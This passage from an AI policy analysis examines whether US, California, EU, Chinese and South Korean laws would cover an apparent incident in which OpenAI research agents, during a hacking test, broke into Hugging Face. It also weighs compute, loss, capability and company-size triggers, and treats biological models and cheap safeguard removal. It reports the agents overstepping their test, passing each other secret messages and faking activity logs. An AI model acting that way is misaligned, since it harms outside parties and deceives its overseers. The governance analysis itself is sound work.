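#### The 2023 federal order

President Biden's order would have covered the event if it had still been in force and the research model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would have had to report the model in advance and later share the results of its red-team tests, even if it didn't plan to release the model. The dangers listed in the order included finding and exploiting software flaws, so a test that ended in a real break-in would arguably have belonged in those results.

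Even under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed but never finished, the government might have learned of the attack on Hugging Face late, because companies would have reported quarterly. Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

#### California's compute line

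As far as public reporting shows, OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model. The research model was highly capable, but Anthropic's disclosure about its own models shows that high capability no longer proves a model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

OpenAI is very probably a large frontier developer, so it must have a safety framework whatever the size of the research model. But the duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models, so the missing figure matters for that duty. An outsider can't check this part of the trigger even for the most closely studied AI incident of the year.

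California officials have not clarified the point. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the threshold refers to the seriousness of the incident rather than compute.

#### California's definition of a critical safety incident

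Even if the research model was above the compute threshold, the break-in still had to be one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of those require harm to have already occurred.

One kind of incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so whether this incident counts depends on the word "injury". Access to five datasets also caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that could make an incident catastrophic.

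The harm requirement was partly a political choice. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that California's legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applied only when there was physical harm. New York's bill at the time also required reports when serious harm was only possible.

The Hugging Face agents come much closer to the fourth kind, which covers deception that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and does not require any harm. Mission Local, reporting on the METR investigation, says the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a clear case of deceiving whoever reads it.

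The incident seems to have shown materially greater *catastrophic* risk, though this is a matter of judgement. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days to attack a real company without anyone telling them to, and the same behaviour aimed at a hospital network or a power company could be very dangerous. One could argue that the agents were only trying to get test answers and did limited damage. But the definition is about what the incident shows about risk, and the damage on this occasion is only part of that.

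Snow gave the state's view 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so it is weak evidence about how the deception clause applies to those findings. The office might have reached the same answer had it seen them. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but this incident was far from ordinary.

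#### California's treatment of evaluations

The deception clause has an exception for evaluations designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour in question, such as a test in which researchers tempt a model to lie about its work. Mission Local describes a broader exception. It summarises the reporting duty as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would rule out the break-in.

OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would fake their logs, and did not intend it to involve Hugging Face. As worded, the exception therefore probably does not apply, and that conclusion depends on the word "designed" rather than "evaluation". A company could reply that a safety test might always reveal misbehaviour, but accepting that argument would extend the exception to nearly every loss of control during research.

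The state's conclusion that the incident was not reportable is defensible but less certain than it sounded. It is correct if the research model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or if the deception did not show enough catastrophic risk to require a report. The fact that OpenAI was running a test is not enough to make the incident unreportable.

#### The proposed repair and the vetoed bill

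California's review of SB 53 addresses part of this problem. If the legislature added loss of control to the definition of a critical safety incident, as Newsom's September order contemplates, and did not require injury, the break-in would count, provided the model met the compute threshold. Legislators would also have to decide how the change applies to tests. The sensible rule would count an agent's misbehavior as an incident only if it reaches beyond the test environment, such as into another company's computers, because misbehavior inside the environment is a test result.

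State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local while he was running for Congress that SB 1047 would have covered the hack because it had "multiple state pathways" to apply. He may be right, but the final version of SB 1047 had a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold, so whether it applied would have depended on the same unknown compute figure and on an unknown cost.

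His criticism of the duties is easier to accept. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argues that the bill would have made companies take extra measures against such losses of control. SB 53 required no audit, though nobody can know whether one would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

#### A lawsuit that needs no AI trigger

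On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two other state laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance law. Neither depends on compute, revenue from AI or the release of a model, so a company that endangered the public with a badly run chemical plant could face the same kind of claim.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. There are two defendants, so if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the penalty would be only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. Either way, a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more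 to the company.

Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Other laboratories have the same problem, which is a reason to want a general rule but not much of a defence for OpenAI.

A company cannot avoid general law by training a model more efficiently or keeping it in-house, but enforcement comes late. Bonta announced an investigation in September, two months after the attack, and filed the suit in November. A lawsuit can't give the state advance notice of a dangerous training run. The state also complains that OpenAI has given investigators mostly public material and redacted documents.

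### The argument for exempting research

China's exemption and the EU's exclusions rest on the reasonable idea that research is different from selling a product. Three arguments support this idea, and the events of 2026 have affected some more than others.

#### Low exposure

A model in a laboratory has a few hundred trained users, while a public chatbot may have hundreds of millions. If the danger is that the model gives bad medical advice or spreads false news, keeping it inside the company removes most of the risk. This argument still holds for the harms that China's 2023 rules mainly address.

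The argument is much weaker for a model that can act by itself. Agents from OpenAI's research model reached Hugging Face customers' data without those customers needing to use the model. Exposure in such cases depends on what the model can connect to, and Axios reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments.

Internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the company's product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but they were not running because this was a research test. A law that applies only from launch therefore misses the period when a company is most likely to run a dangerous model with its safeguards off.

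#### Freedom to experiment

Researchers sometimes have good reason to remove safeguards. OpenAI disabled some so that its models would not refuse the tasks and the test could measure what they were able to do. If a developer needed official permission for each such test, it would run fewer and know less about its own models. A rule that punished companies for bad results would be even worse, because the easiest way for them to avoid punishment would be to stop looking for problems.

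Governments that regulate too soon may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Most AI research involves small models and no obvious danger, and a university that had to file reports on all its AI research would have less time to do it.

These are strong arguments against licensing experiments, but they don't support a complete exemption. A law could let researchers choose their experiments and still require them to contain dangerous models, protect the weights and report escapes. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses already work roughly this way. A high compute threshold also exempts most universities, although it doesn't cover dangerous research on smaller models.

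Waiting until research causes serious harm has become harder to justify. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal view, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Nobody can verify that prediction now, but a reporting duty that applies only after death or injury would make little use of any warning shot.

#### Secrecy

Unreleased models are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Competitors could learn from a public report on one which methods work, and criminals could learn what is worth stealing. The risk of theft gives even a safety-minded regulator a reason to keep some details private.

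Regulators can address most of this objection by keeping reports confidential. Under SB 53, large frontier developers already give the state unpublished summaries of risks from internal use. According to Jiqizhixin, Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to hosting independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to employees', to test strong unreleased models. If the companies think this is workable, secrecy can't be a decisive reason to keep regulators out.

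However, a summary written by the company may not be enough. METR argues that to investigate an incident thoroughly, investigators must be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such access would expose many more secrets than a quarterly summary, so it seems reasonable to reserve it for serious incidents. Someone outside the company would first have to learn about the incident.

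## Biological models, published weights and modified copies

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, and partners including Stanford and Nvidia released Evo 2, a model of DNA. It learned from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code in much the way a chatbot learns from text. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, and it can write new sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. The usual formula for training compute works if each DNA letter counts as one token:

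6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report the same figure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. That figure is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about one forty-fourth of California's.

| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Public |
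| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Closed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Closed |

The figures are from Brixi and colleagues. They list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens for ESM3, which would give only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 771 billion is probably the number of distinct tokens, many of which were repeated during training. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, also puts the total above 10^24 FLOP.

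### How much danger there is

Researchers have used such models to help generate new bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, this raised concerns that someone could apply a similar approach to small viruses with pandemic potential.

A computer-generated design is still a long way from a working organism. To find ESM3's best-known result, a new fluorescent protein, its developers made and tested 96 candidates in a laboratory. Several glowed, including one very different from any known natural protein, but that one was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. A second batch of 96, designed from it, included several about as bright as natural ones. Brixi and colleagues used only computer analysis to check the whole genomes that Evo 2 generated.

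CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that *future* design tools could help people develop more harmful pathogens. *Virologist Opinions* warns that judging risk only by the theoretical potential for misuse may overestimate it. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, build on a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which proposed watching for signs of new abilities and responding if they appear. That approach seems about right given the current evidence, which justifies testing the leading models but doesn't show that any of them could enable an amateur to obtain a pandemic virus.

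Evo 2 also shows that training compute is a poor measure of this danger. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the sequences it generated for such proteins were effectively random. Including those genomes would have taken almost exactly the same compute and might have made the model much more dangerous.

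### The separate line at 10^23

President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained using "primarily biological sequence data". This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, probably because biological models were so much smaller. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the order, puts most of the leading ones at around 10^22 operations. It names only one biological model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained that model, so a US reporting rule would probably not have applied to it.

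The order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models would have covered all three in the table if American companies had built them, whereas a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none. The university's biological model, one of the five invented systems, used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, but the university could have argued that it had no duty to report because the order addressed "companies".

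The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and gene databases, but most of that data was text. Epoch AI points out that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees around ten trillion tokens. Its training data could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, which at 300 tokens each would make up about a fifth of the total. Such a model would have fallen below the general threshold and been exempt from the biological one, yet it might have matched a specialised model that the order covered.

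Compute may also be the wrong measure for biological models. Heim and Koessler are uncertain, because researchers have published little on scaling laws for these models and data quality matters much more than it does for chatbots. They add that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would cover many laboratories. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale as modest or inconsistent.

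The ESM3 paper, by contrast, reports that the model's largest version solved protein-design problems that smaller versions could not. But those versions came from one team and had similar training data, whereas a regulator has to compare models from different teams, whose data may differ in the respect that matters, as Evo 2's did.

A fixed threshold of 10^23 operations would also cover more of the large protein language models each year, many of them harmless, and could still miss a dangerous specialised tool. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the recent rate is 2.2-fold a year, and the leading tools use about a tenth as much compute as the leading language models.

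The biological threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have only the general threshold of 10^26, and the EU's AI Act has no separate figure for biology. No AI law now in force appears to have one.

### Biological models under the general AI laws

Evo 2 is probably not a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act because, like the university's hypothetical model, it doesn't generate language, although its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's test is only indicative, so someone could argue that predicting mutations, locating genes and designing genomes are a "wide range of distinct tasks". If that argument failed, the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to a biological model even if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

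California's definition of a foundation model also requires generality. Evo 2's developers call it a "biological foundation model" with "generalist" abilities, but they mean general within biology. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that is general enough. This has no practical effect yet, because no model in the table is close to 10^26 operations. If training compute grows 3.7-fold a year, a leading biological model would reach that figure about three years after Evo 2, in early 2028.

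China's Interim Measures don't require a model to be general-purpose. The "other content" they cover could well include DNA sequences, so a laboratory that puts a biological model on a website open to anyone in mainland China is probably providing a service to the public. The Arc Institute runs a web page of this kind, where visitors can generate and score sequences with Evo 2.

Most of the resulting duties would suit a biological model poorly, since the Measures mainly concern what the public reads. Article 14 would be useful, because it requires a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity to act, for example by suspending the service, and to report it. The security assessment under Article 17 would almost certainly not apply, because it covers services that can mobilise public opinion, and a model that produces DNA sequences has little capacity to do so.

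### Is publishing the weights a service?

Most developers of biological models don't run a service. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the models in its early dataset had freely downloadable code and weights. ESM3's developers released the weights of a version with 1.4 billion parameters and offered the larger model through an API, which lets them see who is using it.

The Chinese Measures don't mention published weights, so it is unclear whether uploading them is a "service to the public". Neither the CAC nor Chinese law firms appear to have published an interpretation that settles this. The argument that the Measures apply rests on Article 22, which defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services through programmable interfaces "and other means". A download open to everyone is public, and it lets people generate content.

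The duties in AGORA's translation support the opposite view. A provider must sign agreements with registered users (Article 9), protect their inputs and usage records (Article 11), keep the service safe and stable (Article 13), and stop generating illegal content when it finds any (Article 14). Someone who has only uploaded a model file can do none of this, because the model runs on other people's machines and the uploader never sees the inputs. The more natural reading is that the uploader supplies the technology and whoever runs it for the public provides the service. The expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account, which supported one organisation supplying generative AI to another, fits this reading but doesn't address public uploads.

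Whether publishing weights alone triggers regulation hardly matters for the best-known Chinese developers, because a company like DeepSeek also offers a public chatbot and is covered for that. It matters for a laboratory that only publishes weights. A company that downloads those weights and builds a public chatbot is the provider, but a group that downloads them for its own use is exempt.

Under the EU AI Act, offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, so publishing a general-purpose model triggers the Act's rules if done "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that publishes weights to attract customers meets that condition, but a student who uploads a hobby project may not. The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk.

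California treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, but it requires developers to produce a transparency report only for frontier models, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would not have needed one.

Both laws have to work before a model is published, because people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies even if the Commission restricted its access to the market. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore proposes governing the embargo period before a biological model's release, with evaluations that account for what the model could do if someone trained it on additional biological data. Planned publication would then itself trigger regulation, for universities as well as companies. The rule would need to define clearly which models it covers, or it would delay a lot of ordinary science.

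### A small change to a large model

Fine-tuning can change what a model does while using very little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of models before and after fine-tuning that used less than a tenth of the original compute. They found the largest gains on narrow tasks such as mathematics, and note that general abilities usually change little. This is a problem for regulators because a single dangerous skill is also a narrow task.

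In the invented example, a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and published it, and a stranger removed its safeguards with 10^20 FLOP. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the stranger's chip time would cost about $70. The modified model's total compute is

3 × 10^25 + 10^20 = 3.00001 × 10^25 FLOP

The table compares the stranger's 10^20 FLOP with the amount that would make a modifier responsible under each rule. The last two rules are not in force.

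| Rule | Amount needed (FLOP) | How many times more than 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third of the original compute | 10^25 | 100,000 |
| EU, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33,000 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 1,000,000 |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning clause (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 300,000 |
| 15% rule of Pistillo and Villalobos | 4.5 × 10^24 | 45,000 |

None of these rules covers the stranger. China's Measures don't either, because sharing a copy privately is not providing a service to the public. The Measures would apply if the stranger ran the copy as a chatbot open to users in mainland China, since a provider can be an individual.

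The company that trained the original is easier for regulators to reach. In the EU, it has all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk. Since the Commission expects original providers to foresee small modifications, the company should consider before publication how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. California requires less, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model and the company owes the state no transparency report on it. In China, the rules would cover the company if it also offered the model as a public service, but it would still have no control over the stranger's copy.

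Lawmakers could count the original model's training compute toward the total for any modified copy. A dangerous copy would then be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but so would a copy fine-tuned to write better poetry, and their totals would be the same to five significant figures. A rule covering every copy above the threshold would regulate a huge number of harmless copies to reach a few dangerous ones, whose owners are the least likely to report themselves.

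SB 1047 took a more promising approach by requiring the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model, too, did not pose unreasonable risks. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, these "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill would have put the duty on the one party that could act before the copies spread. It would also have made publishing a very capable model legally risky, which was one reason supporters of open models opposed it. However, the invented original used too little compute to be a covered model.

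Small changes matter for biological models too. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might undo the protection gained by leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data. Further training with 1% of Evo 2's original compute would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the 2023 order's biological threshold was more than four times that, and the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards it.

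### Laws that don't depend on the model

One response to these problems is that AI law doesn't have to solve them all. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and expect other regulation to deal with part of that risk. Someone who uses a modified model to break into a company's computers commits a crime whatever the model's training compute. A victim might also sue the person who modified the model or, with more difficulty, the company that published it. But prosecution and lawsuits usually come after the harm, and both require identifying the person responsible, which is hard when the copy runs on a private machine.

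Biosecurity law can act earlier, regardless of who trained the model or how, because someone designing a pathogen eventually needs physical materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering and whether the sequence resembles a known dangerous one. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a US bill, the Biosecurity Modernization Act, that would make such screening mandatory. China's Biosecurity Law already requires developers of biotechnology to classify their work by risk and bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan.

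These laws also have gaps. CSIS considers current US measures ill-equipped to prevent biological threats that involve AI, and warns that future design tools could help people evade existing safeguards. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a May 2025 executive order on dangerous biological research led to new guidance from the National Institutes of Health. That guidance governs research the institutes fund, so a privately funded group could fall outside it. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that developers' voluntary risk assessments won't be enough for biological models either, and notes that society doesn't rely on voluntary agreements to keep live Ebola virus safe in laboratories.

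Governments could also control the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends restricting a narrow set of biological data especially useful for misuse and leaving the vast majority open. Good biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, whereas computing keeps getting cheaper. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also calls data a critical bottleneck. The results from Evo 2 are encouraging, since leaving the viruses out of its training data made the model nearly useless for designing them.

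This is less certain to work for later models. Living things share ancestry, so a model might learn something about dangerous viruses from their harmless relatives, and researchers don't yet know how much. Many viral sequences are already in public databases, so new restrictions on them would come too late. Controls would probably be more effective for data that laboratories haven't produced yet, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour.

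## Triggers based on capability, company size or a combination

The most direct trigger for a law against dangerous models is a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without help. The law would apply once tests showed that a model had that ability. It would cover a dangerous model that a start-up had trained with little compute and leave out a large but harmless one. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to revise it each time training methods improved.

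### Testing for dangerous abilities

Unlike a compute trigger, a capability trigger can't make a company secure a model's weights before training starts, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. By the time a developer has test results, a thief could have taken the weights and employees may have used the model for weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer can test saved copies during training, but a harmless copy halfway through is weak evidence about the finished model.

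A capability trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Governments could make testing compulsory, but the law would then need another criterion, such as compute or company size, to determine who has to test.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. A forum post about a 2024 model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to it. Testers with such limited access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find, because users have much more time and can try techniques discovered after the tests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters. Without that option, testers may see only a refusal even when the model has the ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,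 expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, which could make test results even less reliable.

Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and what would prove that a model has them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want the whole law to depend on settling this, though they would consider an extra trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. That seems the right role for a capability trigger. The criteria should at least be public, so that developers can plan for them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

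### Limits on pre-training loss

Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which can be measured earlier. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, and pre-training loss is its logarithm. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would be an industry commitment, but a law could also use perplexity to decide when a developer must report or test a model.

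Loss is useful as a trigger because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and forecast it even earlier from scaling laws. It also accounts for better pre-training methods. If a new architecture reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the model still meets the threshold.

The proposal came when AI models were improving rapidly, so the companies may not have long to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on company code kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal November model was at 0.732, so at the recent rate the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68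 in about four. That rate is uncertain because it comes from few models and a small test set.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table's figures for four OpenAI models come from a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic Research* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Capability score |
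|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart. A loss trigger would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

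It could miss much more. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

According to Phoenix's *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed-Limit Idea* (2026), Kaplan also objects that companies could easily avoid the limit by changing their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks would mean reading the company's training code and data.

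Comparing loss across companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a page equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is about 23% lower. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble.

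Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Phoenix reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that progress could then be very fast if a company broke the limit or someone stole the unused methods. They still support the proposal because it would provide more time.

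These last concerns apply mainly to a cap. A company that only has to notify a regulator when its model reaches a certain loss has much less reason to rearrange its research. Loss could therefore be useful alongside compute as an early filter, but it would not have separated GPT-4o from o3.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

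### A single score for capability

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents one way to measure overall capability. The index combines nearly 40 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic's index, the source of the 127 and 149, also includes internal benchmarks, so those scores aren't interchangeable with Epoch's public ones.

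In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government use an index of this kind, ideally with some private benchmarks that companies can't train their models to pass. Such an index would detect the gain from reinforcement learning in o3. It would be much worse at detecting a single dangerous skill in an otherwise ordinary model, and it isn't obvious how it would score a model that produces only DNA.

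A legal threshold would also have to allow for error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the law applied to models scoring 155 or higher, nobody could say with confidence whether it covered Gemini 3 Pro.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ because the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points needn't mean the same gain everywhere on the scale. This matters less for a trigger than for a forecast, since a trigger only has to rank models correctly. But the choice of benchmarks and statistical method can change the ranking too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026. A law would have to specify a version of the index, or a model could cross the threshold because Epoch had changed its statistical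 method.

Lifland and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't depend on a capability score. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor can check a completion date much more easily than a model's capabilities, although someone would still have to decide which tasks count as AI research. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement lacks a trigger, and this rule could provide one.

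### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers, whatever models they train. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The total includes only spending on broadly capable models, so it would probably exclude a carmaker's spending on self-driving software.

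One argument for regulating AI companies, rather than approving each model separately, is that they resemble banks more than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug normally doesn't become more dangerous through something its manufacturer does later. A safe financial product, however, can suddenly become risky if the bank's internal processes fail. AI developers can also change the risks of their products, because they keep modifying their models, connecting them to new tools and using them to monitor other models.

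A company trigger also covers risks from combinations of models. A developer might have a highly autonomous model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pose little danger alone, but the two together could be very dangerous. Hundreds of small models working together could also be dangerous, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold. Since the company reports at regular intervals, nobody has to decide whether its latest update counts as a new model.

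The company trigger can apply earliest, before the first training run. It would also cover the very large internal model if its developer spent enough on research. It would cover few companies unnecessarily, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. Some of the companies covered might have nothing dangerous, but they could afford the paperwork.

Research spending can be hard to verify. Legislators can follow company finances more easily than training methods, but a private company's research budget is usually secret, and accountants can disagree about whether an engineer's salary counts as research or customer support. A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this kind of splitting, for example through tests of common control in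 banking, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are involved. California already counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold.

#### The small, capable company

The start-up in the invented examples trained its model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips would have cost about $3.5 million. Even if the start-up spent a hundred times as much on staff and failed experiments, its total would be about $350 million, well short of $1 billion, so the law wouldn't apply to it. Yet its model has the same dangerous abilities as the models of much larger companies.

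Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this as perhaps the more concerning objection to their proposal. They reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, so a law for those companies will remain necessary even if it isn't enough. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had such systems, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise, they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of frontier models.

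This is a reasonable argument for including a company trigger in the law, but a less convincing one for relying mainly on company size, because models with published weights have been less than a year behind the leading closed models. A government that learned of a new danger from a large developer might have only months before small developers could reproduce it.

### Joining triggers with "or" and "and"

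A law can miss fewer dangerous models if it applies when either of two conditions is met. If it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* shown to have a dangerous ability, it would cover the start-up's model once someone had tested it. The EU does something similar by letting the Commission designate models below its compute threshold. The drawback is more over-inclusion, since the law would still cover every harmless model above the threshold.

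Requiring a company to meet both conditions narrows a law's coverage, and each further requirement gives companies another way to be exempt. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both enough compute and enough revenue, which spares small companies but also leaves out a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the developer's whole business under the law. They think this could be a sensible step towards a pure company trigger. The combination would cover many of the efficient Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in December, if the company had also trained one model above the threshold.

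A more promising combination for small developers is a low compute threshold for notification, followed by tests that determine further duties. This is the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, but set well below the frontier. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP that also applied to specialised models would cover both the start-up's model and the university's biological model. That is a thousand times lower than California's threshold, so if efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would take almost four years to become as easy to stay under as California's is now (6^3.86 ≈ 1,000).

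A small office could process short forms for the 324 or more models that were probably above this threshold in 2025, but it couldn't test them all thoroughly. It would have to run inexpensive tests on most and choose a few for closer study, and it would sometimes choose wrongly. The threshold would still miss an outsider who uses 10^20 FLOP to remove a published model's safeguards.

### South Korea's three conditions

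South Korea already has a combined trigger. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 32 requires companies to manage risks throughout the life of a large-scale AI system and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A system is covered only if it meets all three conditions listed in the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026): its training used at least 10^26 operations, it applies cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the last condition as also covering danger to life and physical safety.

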